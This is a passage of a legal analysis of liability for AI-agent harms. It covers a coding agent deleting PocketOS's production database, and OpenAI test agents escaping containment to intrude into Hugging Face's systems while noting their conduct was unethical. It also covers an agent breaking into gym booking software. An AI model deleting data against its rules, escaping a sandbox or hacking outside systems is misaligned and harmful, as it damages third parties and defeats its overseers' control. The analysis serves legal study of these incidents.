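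Herbosch bases his proposals on incentives. He argues that people who never chose to deal with an agent, like Adler, should have claims against both its developer and its deployer. Developers should generally be strictly liable, while a deployer's duty of care should grow with what it knows about the agent. He would make exceptions for developers when a deployer's informed, voluntary decision caused the harm, or when much of the technology's benefit goes to the public. Insurance schemes or subsidies could then cover part of the loss.

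The exception for informed decisions is risky for strangers. Adler could lose her claim against the developer because the pottery studio had read a frank warning, and then she could sue only the studio, which is small. Herbosch also treats the model provider and the agent builder as one "developer" because he thinks the same principles would divide liability between them. He doesn't propose a share for the tool operator.

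### Lost data and the economic loss rule

Adler lost violins, which are plainly property, but PocketOS lost data and working time, so it would first have to show that the economic loss rule does not bar its claim. Under this rule, plaintiffs often cannot recover purely financial losses in negligence, and they consistently cannot in product liability. If the parties have a contract, courts usually expect them to rely on it for such losses.

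PocketOS would argue that its database was property and that Cursor's agent destroyed it. If a court agreed, PocketOS could claim the cost of restoring the data and probably the business it lost as a result. If not, it would mostly have to rely on its contracts with Cursor and Railway.

US courts have reached different conclusions about data in other contexts. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court held that a claim for conversion, the tort of wrongfully taking or withholding someone's property, can cover electronic records. But in *Ward General v. Employers Fire* (2003), a California appeal court held that a company's loss of a database was not a "direct physical loss" under its insurance policy, because the storage equipment was undamaged.

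Neither decision settles PocketOS's claim, because *Thyroff* was about keeping records from their owner and *Ward* was about the wording of a policy. The better view is that deleting a customer database is more like burning a filing cabinet than losing a sale, because someone else's action destroyed something specific and valuable that the owner already had. A court might still hesitate to extend tort law to every lost file when the companies could have dealt with the risk by contract.

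PocketOS's customers, the car-rental firms, would find it harder to recover damages. They could argue that the booking records belonged to them, even though the records were in PocketOS's database. If that argument failed, their loss would be purely financial. California has sometimes allowed claims for such losses, as in *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), where a restaurant lost business because a contractor hired by its landlord was slow to finish renovations. But in 2019 the state's supreme court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. The rental firms would have to show that their situation was more like the restaurant's, for example because Cursor or Railway knew that PocketOS's customers depended on its work.

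US law restricts the use of later improvements, such as Railway's longer deletion delay, as evidence more than the EU directive does. Under the federal rules of evidence, PocketOS could not use that change at all to prove negligence or a defect, though it could still point to the delay the dashboard already had.

### Proving the cause

A victim has to show that the defendant's carelessness or the defect more likely than not caused the harm. This can be hard to prove when even a good agent sometimes fails. Suppose a carelessly tested agent makes a serious error in 3 of every 10,000 tasks, and proper testing would have reduced that to 2. Only one error in three is due to the poor testing, so no victim can show that it probably caused her loss. If proper testing would have reduced the rate to 1 in 10,000, two errors in three are due to the poor testing, so every victim can show that it probably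 caused her loss.

Herbosch notes that courts have softened this all-or-nothing result mainly in medical malpractice cases, by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery. If a court did something similar for Adler in the first example, she might receive a third of her loss, or $300,000. Herbosch also suggests shifting the burden of proof to developers and deployers, who would then have good reason to keep proper logs.

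A missing safeguard is easier to link to a particular accident. Adler could ask whether the studio's owner would have approved the restart if the agent had shown her the fault. The builder might argue that the owner approved everything, and her past approvals would be good evidence of that. Unlike Kaya in Germany, Adler could obtain the logs under the broad US rules on pre-trial disclosure, even from companies she had not sued.

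The builder could not normally escape liability just because the studio was also careless. A builder should expect careless use of an agent, and a jury can divide the responsibility between the two.

### Dividing a $900,000 loss

Assume a jury finds all four companies liable to Adler and assigns 40% of the fault to the agent builder, 30% to the studio, 20% to the kiln company and 10% to the model provider. The agent builder is a start-up that has since gone bankrupt and has no insurance.

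| Company | Share of fault | Pays under several-only liability | Final cost under joint and several liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent builder | 40% | $0 | $0 |
| Pottery studio | 30% | $270,000 | $450,000 |
| Kiln company | 20% | $180,000 | $300,000 |
| Model provider | 10% | $90,000 | $150,000 |
| **Adler receives** | | **$540,000** | **$900,000** |

Under several-only liability, each company owes only its own share, so Adler bears the builder's $360,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the whole $900,000 from the model provider, which would then claim $450,000 from the studio and $300,000 from the kiln company. These amounts assume that the three solvent companies divide the builder's share in proportion to their own shares, a ratio of 3 to 2 to 1 for the studio, kiln company and model provider. Nguyen and colleagues found that American law usually divides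 uncollectible shares this way. If the studio also could not pay its increased share, more of the loss would fall on the other two.

California would apply joint and several liability to Adler's loss, because it limits defendants to their own shares only for harm such as pain and suffering. Many states instead set a fault threshold. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the full amount only if it bears more than 50% of the fault. None of the four bears that much, so Adler would receive only $540,000 there.

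Treating an agent as an employee could affect whether a defendant exceeds these thresholds. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury assigned 45% of the fault to an employer and 19% to its employee. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% put the employer above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

Most states reduce a victim's compensation by her share of the fault, and many give her nothing if that share reaches 50% or 51%. A few bar her claim if she was at fault at all. These rules would be a serious risk for PocketOS, which had left a powerful token in a file and had no recent separate backup.

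### How mock jurors divided the blame

In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment on what happens when people blame the AI itself. They recruited 199 US participants online and gave each of them two of four fictional cases. (They call the AI company the "deployer" and the person using its system the "user".)

In one case resembling PocketOS's, a restaurant owner and his neighbour, who owns an electronics shop, share a web server. The restaurant owner gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website. It finds the server full and deletes old order data without asking. Most of the data belongs to the shop, which loses $100,000. The shop's owner had set up the server and ignored two emails recommending backups.

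Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI company and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and had to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and could then change their answers.

Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. In the data-loss case, participants blamed it in 37% of answers. One participant gave the AI system 65% of the blame because it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company that made it separately.

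The researchers measured in two ways where this blame went. Three participants had all given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. Their second answers were:

| Participant | Victim | AI company | User |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first participant moved all the AI system's blame to the company. The second spread it in proportion to the existing shares. The third gave the victim and the user much more than their proportional shares and reduced the company's share.

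Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, 71 (73%) moved at least some of that blame to the victim, the user or both. That count includes the second participant, who arguably treated everyone alike. Compared with a proportional division, 26 of 95 answers (27%) shifted blame to the victim or the user. This second measure is fairer unless one already believes that the company should answer for everything its system does.

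Learning about the legal consequences made little difference. None of the four rules tested had a statistically significant effect on its own. Together, they raised the chance of a result on the victim's side of the relevant threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). One participant reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve his claim, but gave the same reasons as before.

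Nguyen and colleagues conclude that joint and several liability for careless AI companies and users would protect victims without tempting jurors to invent fault. The rule would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves. The claim about jurors is less certain. For a rule that applies above 50% fault, the results are compatible with an effect of almost 15 points. All the participants had degrees and decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. The experiment also included only one AI company and no tool operator among the defendants, so it cannot show how a jury would treat Anthropic, Cursor and Railway together.

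### Blaming the AI in court

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

In Adler's case, AB 316 covers the model provider, the agent builder and the studio. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was more at fault. The studio cannot use the defense that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable studio could have foreseen the restart. Because the two arguments are similar, AB 316 probably changes how defendants present their cases more than it changes who wins.

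Srinivasan notes that the law does not say how to allocate liability when several companies' systems interact. It removes the same defence for all of them and leaves a jury to divide the fault, which may be impossible if nobody recorded what passed between the agents. She proposes mandatory logs of each handover, verifiable identities for agents and explicit allocation rules, which could presume that the builder of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible. Colorado has adopted a narrower allocation rule. Nguyen and colleagues report that from 2027, developers and deployers sued there for discrimination over certain automated decisions will be liable according to their relative fault.

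AB 316 may not cover tool operators. A company like Railway that merely receives an agent's request has arguably not developed, modified or used the AI, so it could still tell a jury that the agent acted autonomously.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has criticised the same defence. At an event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He said that when AI companies had claimed a system was out of human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

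That does not describe PocketOS, whose agent broke its written rules. Brinsa argues that the agent still never exceeded the access it had been given. The token did allow what the agent did, but PocketOS had not given the agent that token.

In 2024, as an FTC commissioner, Ferguson opposed the agency's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that a provider should not be liable for a product that customers could misuse unless it knew or had reason to know that they would. On that view, a model provider would not be responsible for every harmful agent that someone built with its model.

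Five days after the Austin event, International Business Times' *The FTC Is Reportedly Opening a Major Probe* (2026) reported that the FTC planned to demand information and testimony from executives at leading AI companies. An FTC case could lead to penalties or new obligations for an agent maker. But the FTC Act gives victims no right to sue, so Adler would still need her tort claims.

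## Contracts and insurance between businesses

A business that loses money because of an agent usually has to rely on its contracts to recover the loss. In the US, the economic loss rule blocks many of its tort claims, and the EU's Product Liability Directive gives only individuals a right to compensation. The business will also have accepted its suppliers' standard terms, which often limit tort claims as well as contractual ones.

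### What the suppliers' terms provide

The three kinds of clause that matter most are caps, exclusions and indemnities. A cap sets the most that a supplier will pay, however large the loss. An exclusion removes liability for certain losses, even those below the cap. An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other party.

The comparison below uses Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* for Cursor and Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026). OpenAI's clauses on agents come from its *Service terms* (2026), and its other clauses come from its services agreement of May 2025. OpenAI replaced that agreement in January 2026, but ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* indicates that the new one kept the twelve-month cap and the exclusion of indirect losses.

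| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Cursor | Railway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost data and profits | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Lost data, revenue and profits, even if direct | Lost data and the cost of recovering it, lost business |
| Effect of gross negligence | None stated | Lifts cap and exclusion | Lifts cap only | Lifts cap and exclusions |
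| Supplier's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity includes | Claims about its inputs | Claims about its own applications | Claims from use that breaches the agreement | Claims from its own negligence |
| Customer answers for | All activity under its account | All activity under its account | Its users' activity and login security | All use of the access Railway provides |
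| Agents and outside tools | No responsibility for third-party features | Customer answers for agents' actions; apps at its own risk | Customer bears the risk of automatic execution | No warranty for third-party services |

All four suppliers will, within limits, defend a customer accused of copyright infringement over their service, but none promises to defend a customer whose agent has deleted someone's records.

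Gross negligence means an extreme lack of care. Anthropic makes no exception for it, but this may matter less than it seems, because California law governs its contracts with US customers and the state's courts generally refuse to enforce releases from liability for future gross negligence.

OpenAI has the most explicit clause on agents, which ConductAtlas dates to 30 September 2026. Customers must set "appropriate limits", review what the agents do and take responsibility for any purchases. Tool operators are adopting similar terms. Vercel's *Updates to legal terms* explains that the web hosting company has changed its terms to cover actions that AI takes on a customer's account, including third-party AI that the customer has connected. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gets a similar result from a clause that doesn't mention AI. Its customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts,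 authorised or not, unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement.

Railway's agreement defines a customer's authorised users as its employees, consultants, contractors and "agents", a word that almost certainly means human or corporate representatives here. PocketOS could argue that Cursor's software was never an authorised user, but that argument would help it little, because the customer is liable for every use of the access Railway provided.

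### PocketOS's claims under these terms

PocketOS had contracts with Cursor and Railway. It had no contract with Anthropic, and so no contractual claim against Anthropic, unless it had connected its own Anthropic account to Cursor.

There is no public record of which versions of the terms PocketOS had accepted. Railway's enterprise agreement dates from January 2026, three months before the deletion, but PocketOS is a small firm and may well have been on Railway's *Terms of Service*, which also cap damages. Anysphere has revised its master agreement since SpaceX bought the company, and now sells Cursor as Grok Build. The calculation below therefore illustrates how terms like these work and does not establish what PocketOS is owed.

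Suppose that PocketOS paid Cursor $200 a month and Railway $300 a month for at least a year, and that the lost weekend cost it $60,000 in staff time, refunds and customers who left.

| Supplier and terms | Limit | Most it would owe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | No contract with PocketOS | $0 |
| Cursor, terms of service | Six months' fees, or $100 if greater | $1,200 |
| Cursor, master agreement | Twelve months' fees | $2,400 |
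| Railway, enterprise agreement | Twelve months' fees | $3,600 |

The six-month limit comes from Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which apply to customers without a master agreement. At best, PocketOS would recover $6,000, a tenth of its loss. It might recover far less from Railway if its bill was small. Railway's *Pay only for what your app uses, by the second* lists a minimum of $20 a month for professional users, and a year at that price would give a cap of $240.

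PocketOS would probably recover less than $6,000, because Railway's exclusions apply first. Railway excludes liability for the loss, interruption and recovery of data, which includes nearly everything that happened to PocketOS. It also makes customers responsible for their own backups and warns them not to use Railway as the only place they keep their data.

PocketOS might still ask for a service credit. Railway promises 99.5% monthly availability in its enterprise agreement. A 30-hour outage would reduce April's availability to 95.8% and earn a credit of 25% of the monthly fee, or $75. If the outage lasted more than 36 hours, the credit would be the full $300. Railway would answer that its service ran the whole time and merely carried out a deletion.

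The claim against Cursor depends partly on how PocketOS set up the agent. Anysphere makes customers "solely responsible" for the results if they enable automatic execution of code. If Jer Crane is right that the agent was in Cursor's read-only plan mode, this clause may not apply. Under the master agreement, PocketOS could also argue that Cursor breached its warranty that the service would perform substantially as documented. The ordinary terms contain no such warranty. Ten months before the deletion, Cursor had put the risk of relying on its AI's suggestions on users, according to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025).

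PocketOS's best hope of a large payment would be to prove gross negligence. Against Cursor, it could cite the plan mode bug that an employee had acknowledged four months earlier. That might lift the cap, but Anysphere's exclusion of lost data has no exception for gross negligence, so PocketOS would have to persuade a court not to enforce it. Against Railway, proving gross negligence would remove both the cap and the exclusions. PocketOS would point out that Railway's API deleted data immediately, although its dashboard delayed deletions. That looks like a serious oversight, but probably not gross negligence, because many other APIs also delete data immediately.

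PocketOS could face claims from the rental firms. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, described some of them as unable to operate without his software. Whether PocketOS had capped its liability to them is not public. If it hadn't, it could owe its customers everything they lost while recovering almost nothing from its suppliers. PocketOS might still have to pay if a rental firm sued Railway instead. Under the enterprise agreement, PocketOS would have to reimburse Railway for losses resulting from PocketOS's negligence, such as leaving a powerful token in a file, and the agreement's liability cap doesn't apply to that promise.

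### The missing contract between model provider and tool operator

Railway normally has no contract with Anthropic or Cursor about a customer's agent. If Railway had to compensate a victim, it could not rely on any agreed share, cap or indemnity to recover money from Anthropic. It would need a claim under the general law on contribution, which in the US usually requires both companies to be liable in tort to the same victim. It would also have no contractual right to see the agent's logs.

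The lack of a contract can also hurt the model provider. Anysphere disclaims warranties on behalf of the companies that supply its AI models, but its liability cap covers only itself and its affiliates. The master agreement also denies rights to any other outsider. So if PocketOS sued Anthropic in tort and overcame the economic loss rule, Anthropic could not easily rely on the $2,400 cap.

Anthropic might then make a claim against Cursor. Anthropic's standard terms require customers to defend it against outside claims "related to" their own or their users' inputs, and the liability cap does not apply to this duty. Every harmful action by an agent follows from some input, so on a broad reading Cursor could have to pay PocketOS's whole loss through Anthropic, even though Cursor had capped its direct liability to PocketOS. A court might instead read the clause as covering only claims about the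 input itself, such as stolen data. Cursor is also a large enough customer that it may have negotiated different terms.

App catalogues can supply the missing contract between a tool operator and the company behind an agent. OpenAI's service terms require anyone who adds a custom app to ChatGPT to accept its terms for app developers. A tool operator that publishes its own app there therefore has a contract with OpenAI, which provides both the model and the agent. This does not help when an agent finds an API by itself, as happened at PocketOS.

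### What a contract cannot do

A contract binds only those who agree to it. The violin dealer Ruth Adler never accepted the terms of the pottery studio's agent, so they cannot reduce what she recovers for the fire. Anthropic applies its liability cap even to "strict product liability", but only as far as the law permits and only against its customers. The cap does not affect someone like Ines Vogel, the translator with the burst pipe, because the Product Liability Directive forbids contract terms that limit a victim's claim.

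Such a cap can still change who finally pays. In Vogel's case, the agent builder compensated her in full and could recover €3,360 from the model provider. If the builder had bought the model on terms like Anthropic's and paid €2,000 in fees over the previous year, it could recover at most €2,000. The model provider might also argue that the builder's payment to Vogel was an excluded indirect loss. A contract can therefore leave the builder bearing more of the loss even without the recourse waiver that the directive allows for small software makers.

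### Should contracts decide who pays?

The argument for letting businesses divide liability by contract is that the customer usually knows what is at stake. Railway, a hosting company, charges by computing use and has little idea whether a database holds a hobbyist's recipes or the bookings of every car-rental firm in a city. If it were liable for any loss, it would have to charge the hobbyist for the risk created by the rental business. A low cap on liability keeps hosting cheap, and customers with valuable data can make backups, buy insurance or pay for better terms.

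A calculation weakens this argument. Suppose that each year one customer in 10,000 loses $100,000 through a deletion that the supplier could have prevented. Full liability would cost the supplier an annual average of $10 per customer. Most businesses would willingly pay that, but standard terms rarely give them the option. The price would be harder to set if a few customers had $50 million at stake, though capping liability at $250,000 would address that problem better than capping it at a year's fees.

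Small deployers also can't bargain over the terms, which they accept by signing up. Anthropic can change its terms by posting the new version 30 days in advance. Deployers can't easily examine what they are buying either. Anysphere forbids customers to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate" its service, which could deter a deployer from testing how the agent responds to an attack. A customer that breaks this rule loses the cap on its own liability.

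Low caps also weaken the supplier's financial reason to prevent losses. A supplier that risks a few thousand dollars per accident won't redesign its API for that reason alone. Concern for its reputation can make up for this, as when Railway added its deletion delay within days. But by then Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). A small business that lost its data without that publicity would probably not have prompted the change.

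Contracts seem a reasonable way to divide losses between companies like Anthropic and Cursor, which both have lawyers and can test the model. They work badly when only the supplier can take a precaution, such as adding an undo function, and the customer cannot negotiate for it and may not know it is missing.

### What insurance covers

A deployer whose suppliers owe it almost nothing can try to insure the loss, but ordinary business policies leave large gaps. General liability insurance covers injury to other people and damage to their property. The standard US form has long specified that electronic data is not tangible property, so this insurance would normally pay for Adler's violins but not for the rental firms' booking records.

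Cyber insurance is closer to what PocketOS needed. It often pays for restoring data and for lost income, usually after a waiting period of several hours. But many policies cover only losses caused by a security breach. PocketOS would have to argue that the agent's use of a token it had found counts as unauthorised access, and the insurer would point out that PocketOS had installed the agent itself. A policy that also covers accidental system failures would avoid much of this argument. For claims by the rental firms, PocketOS would need professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in the services a company sells.

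Insurers have begun to exclude AI from such policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. The broadest applies to injury and property damage and to harms such as defamation. If the pottery studio's insurer had added it, the studio might have had to pay for the violins itself. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for some professional and management liability policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Under that wording, PocketOS could lose its cover for claims by its customers just because a coding agent was involved.

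The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought permission from US regulators to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. The insurers are concerned, in part, that a fault in a widely used model could bring thousands of claims in the same week.

Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla first assesses the AI system, and the policy pays out if the system performs worse than expected, for example if its accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. This cover suits a chatbot that gradually deteriorates better than it suits PocketOS, whose agent may have been performing at its usual standard when it made one disastrous mistake. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in San Francisco,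 links cover for agents to audits against its own safety standard. These audits could encourage builders to add confirmation steps, and would give small deployers some of the testing they can't do themselves.

The suppliers' caps also limit what a deployer's insurer can recover. An insurer that pays PocketOS normally takes over PocketOS's claims against Cursor and Railway, but with no better rights than PocketOS had. If it pays out $60,000 and can recover at most $6,000, it will have to charge deployers for most of the risk, including the part that only their suppliers can reduce.

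## The Hugging Face intrusion and the bills that followed

Contracts divide losses among companies that have chosen to deal with each other, but they do little for a company when someone else's agents enter its systems without permission. This happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that a large group of AI agents had entered part of its production systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment. According to the law firm DWT (2026), an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents carried out the intrusion and more than 1,200 exchanged messages to coordinate it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a later court complaint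 that dates the intrusion to 10 and 11 July and alleges that Hugging Face's servers disclosed confidential information.

In the PocketOS case, four companies could blame one another. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had developed the model, deployed the agents and set their task, so it could share the blame only with the victim, Hugging Face. The two companies presumably have a contract, since Hugging Face hosts some of OpenAI's open models, but a hosting agreement hardly amounts to consent to an intrusion.

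### A negligence claim

Hugging Face's most natural claim would be that a company testing agents' hacking skills owes reasonable care to the owners of systems the agents might reach. Two allegations in the complaint would support that claim. The first is that OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards that normally stop its models from attempting high-risk cyber activity. The second is that OpenAI took a compromised part of the test environment offline on 5 July, then resumed testing on 7 July, three days before the intrusion. If the second allegation is true, OpenAI had a recent warning that its containment was failing.

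OpenAI could answer that it had to remove the safeguards, because testing a model that refuses to attempt an attack shows little about what it could do. That is a good reason, but removing the safeguards made reliable containment more important.

Hugging Face's case should be easier to prove than most cases about agents. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior compares such cases to a driverless car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the event itself. The presence of test agents on an unrelated company's servers seems to justify a similar inference. Hugging Face could also use the detailed reports that OpenAI and METR published on 26 August.

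The economic loss rule is a bigger obstacle. Hugging Face's losses were presumably only financial (investigators' fees, staff time and the cost of replacing credentials), with no injury or broken equipment. PocketOS could at least point to a deleted database, but an intruder who copies data leaves the original in place.

Hugging Face had no opportunity to negotiate over OpenAI's tests, so the usual argument for relying on contracts is weak here. Courts' fear of endless claims from everyone who loses money indirectly is a better reason to reject claims from a platform's customers than from the company whose own systems the agents entered. A court would therefore have good grounds to let Hugging Face's claim proceed.

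US product liability would add little. It applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product, and OpenAI was still testing this model internally.

### Hacking laws and intent

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), would avoid the economic loss problem. It lets victims sue for compensation, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year, and it counts the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems as a loss.

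But the CFAA provisions that best fit this case require that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt this requirement suits an agent acting on its own. The CFAA also excludes civil claims under it for negligent software design, so Hugging Face could not simply present its negligence claim as a hacking claim.

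The complaint cites METR's finding that some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If human employees had written this, a court might well attribute their knowledge to OpenAI. But US agency law does not treat software as an agent, so a claimant would probably have to show that someone at the company had the necessary state of mind.

According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), the complaint tries to do this by alleging that employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires someone to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An engineer who restarted the tests after a hurried repair may have been careless or even reckless,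 but that would not meet this standard. It would be much closer to wilful blindness if the engineer suspected that the agents were entering outside systems and stopped reading the alerts.

California's computer-crime law requires the defendant to have acted "knowingly", which raises the same difficulty. AB 316 prevents OpenAI from arguing that its agents caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the access.

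### Abnormally dangerous activities

A company that blasts rock or stores explosives must generally pay for the resulting harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, this strict liability applies to an activity that meets two conditions:

- It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.
- It is not in common usage.

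Few companies test hundreds of agents with hacking skills, so the activity is clearly uncommon. The risk of physical harm is harder to establish. An agent that entered a hospital's systems could injure someone, but the rule compensates only for physical harm, and Hugging Face suffered none.

Hugging Face would also have to show that the risk remains high despite reasonable care. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway car. Careful handling could have prevented the leak, so the court considered negligence law adequate. By the same reasoning, evidence that OpenAI could easily have contained its agents would weaken a strict liability claim, though it would strengthen a claim for negligence.

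Incidents at other companies might help show whether reasonable care can prevent such intrusions. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May. If three well-funded developers all failed to contain their models, perhaps reasonable care is not enough, although all three may simply have been careless.

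Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they consider AI socially useful. The usefulness of AI in general seems too broad a test, since the activity in question is running hacking tests that could reach strangers' systems. Even if a court considered only that activity, the lack of physical harm would probably defeat a strict liability claim by Hugging Face.

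### Should weak security reduce the compensation?

OpenAI would surely criticise Hugging Face's defences, since the agents exploited numerous vulnerabilities in its systems. California reduces compensation for negligence by the victim's share of the fault, but courts generally don't reduce it for intentional wrongs. If Hugging Face could prove intent, its own carelessness would matter much less.

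There is a reasonable case for some reduction because only Hugging Face can repair its own systems, and criminals look for the same weaknesses as OpenAI's agents. But most large systems contain undiscovered flaws, and hundreds of agents working in parallel can find some that a competent security team would miss. If courts treated every such flaw as the victim's fault, strangers would have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments. The complaint similarly accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions.

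A fairer rule would count only precautions that the victim should have taken against ordinary attackers, and reduce compensation only for the loss those precautions would have prevented. Suppose an intrusion costs a platform $2 million, including $500,000 because the platform had ignored a known flaw for months. If a jury considers the platform 40% to blame for that part, its compensation falls by $200,000 to $1.8 million. Applying the 40% to the whole loss would reduce compensation by $800,000, mostly for damage the platform could not reasonably have prevented.

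Weak security would matter more if the platform's users sued over their stolen data. They could seek damages from both the platform and the company whose agents took the data, and the two would dispute how much each should pay.

### The lawsuit by LASST

Hugging Face had not sued OpenAI by early October, and news reports mention no settlement. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that LASST had acted because Hugging Face, the "obvious potential plaintiff", had not, and suggested there were "structural reasons" for this. Hugging Face hosts models from many AI companies, so it may have commercial reasons to avoid suing one of the largest.

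LASST cannot claim compensation under California's computer-crime law, because only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can. It relies instead on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a plaintiff to base a claim on a breach of another law. The plaintiff must itself have lost money or property, and LASST says that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the intrusion.

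The staff time LASST spent on briefings may be enough to let it sue OpenAI. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can sue over staff time it spent responding to a practice that threatened its mission, as long as that time was not spent on the lawsuit. OpenAI could argue that the briefings were part of LASST's normal work. The company calls the suit "completely without merit".

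LASST seeks no damages, so a victory would not establish how much a company like Hugging Face could recover. It wants an injunction to stop OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through agents. But that wording largely repeats existing law, and another unintended escape might not violate the injunction. LASST's request for an order against unfair business practices could be more useful if the court applied it to how OpenAI contains its tests.

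More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the intrusion, according to Axios. Hugging Face still has time to sue, since the limitation period is two years under the CFAA and three under California's computer-crime law.

### The gym booking in Australia

Axios describes a much smaller incident in Australia. A man left it to his AI agent to get him a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the reservation software and removed someone who already had a place.

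Unlike OpenAI's agents, this one was working for a consumer. His request was innocent, since people often get into full classes after a cancellation. Under the US rules, he would probably not be liable for hacking, because he neither intended it nor knew about it. A negligence claim against him would also be weak unless he had been warned that the agent might break into the system.

The developer had a better opportunity to prevent the intrusion, because it could test how its agent behaves when a legitimate route is closed. But the booking company might find it easiest to pursue the consumer. If he had an account with the company, its terms may well have made him responsible for everything done through that account, as AWS's and Railway's terms do for their customers. The consumer could then be the only one with a contractual duty to pay, even though he knew the least about the agent.

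In practice, probably nobody would sue. The displaced customer lost a place in one class, and the booking company could cancel the reservation. If an agent caused the same trouble at thousands of gyms, the total cost could be considerable, but each claim would still be too small to justify a lawyer. Liability would influence the developer only if public authorities pursued such cases or claimants brought class actions.

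### Four proposals

Of the four proposals below, only the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act clearly came after the intrusion. The similarly named AI AGENT Act is a separate bill about consumers' agents.

| Proposal | Standard of fault | Who pays | Losses covered | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI LEAD Act | Lack of reasonable care or breach of warranty; strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects | Developers; deployers in some cases | Injury, property damage, financial and reputational loss, serious emotional harm | Introduced in the Senate on 29 September 2025 and referred to the Judiciary Committee |
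| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley-Murphy) | Developers: lack of reasonable safeguards when they knew or should have known that the agent could hack. Deployers: knowledge that the agent would recklessly cause harm | Developers and deployers | Damage and loss from hacking | Reported as introduced in the Senate on 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Strict liability | Developers | Harm to third parties | Draft released in October 2026 |
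| Future of Life Institute model bill | Strict liability, with no need to prove a defect | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic harm only | Model text published in July 2026 |

Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), introduced in the U.S. Senate by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would go furthest in replacing ordinary product liability. It covers financial loss, so the economic loss rule would no longer block such claims. It would also void contract terms in which a developer unreasonably limits its liability to a deployer, and Anysphere's cap of twelve months' fees would be an obvious candidate.

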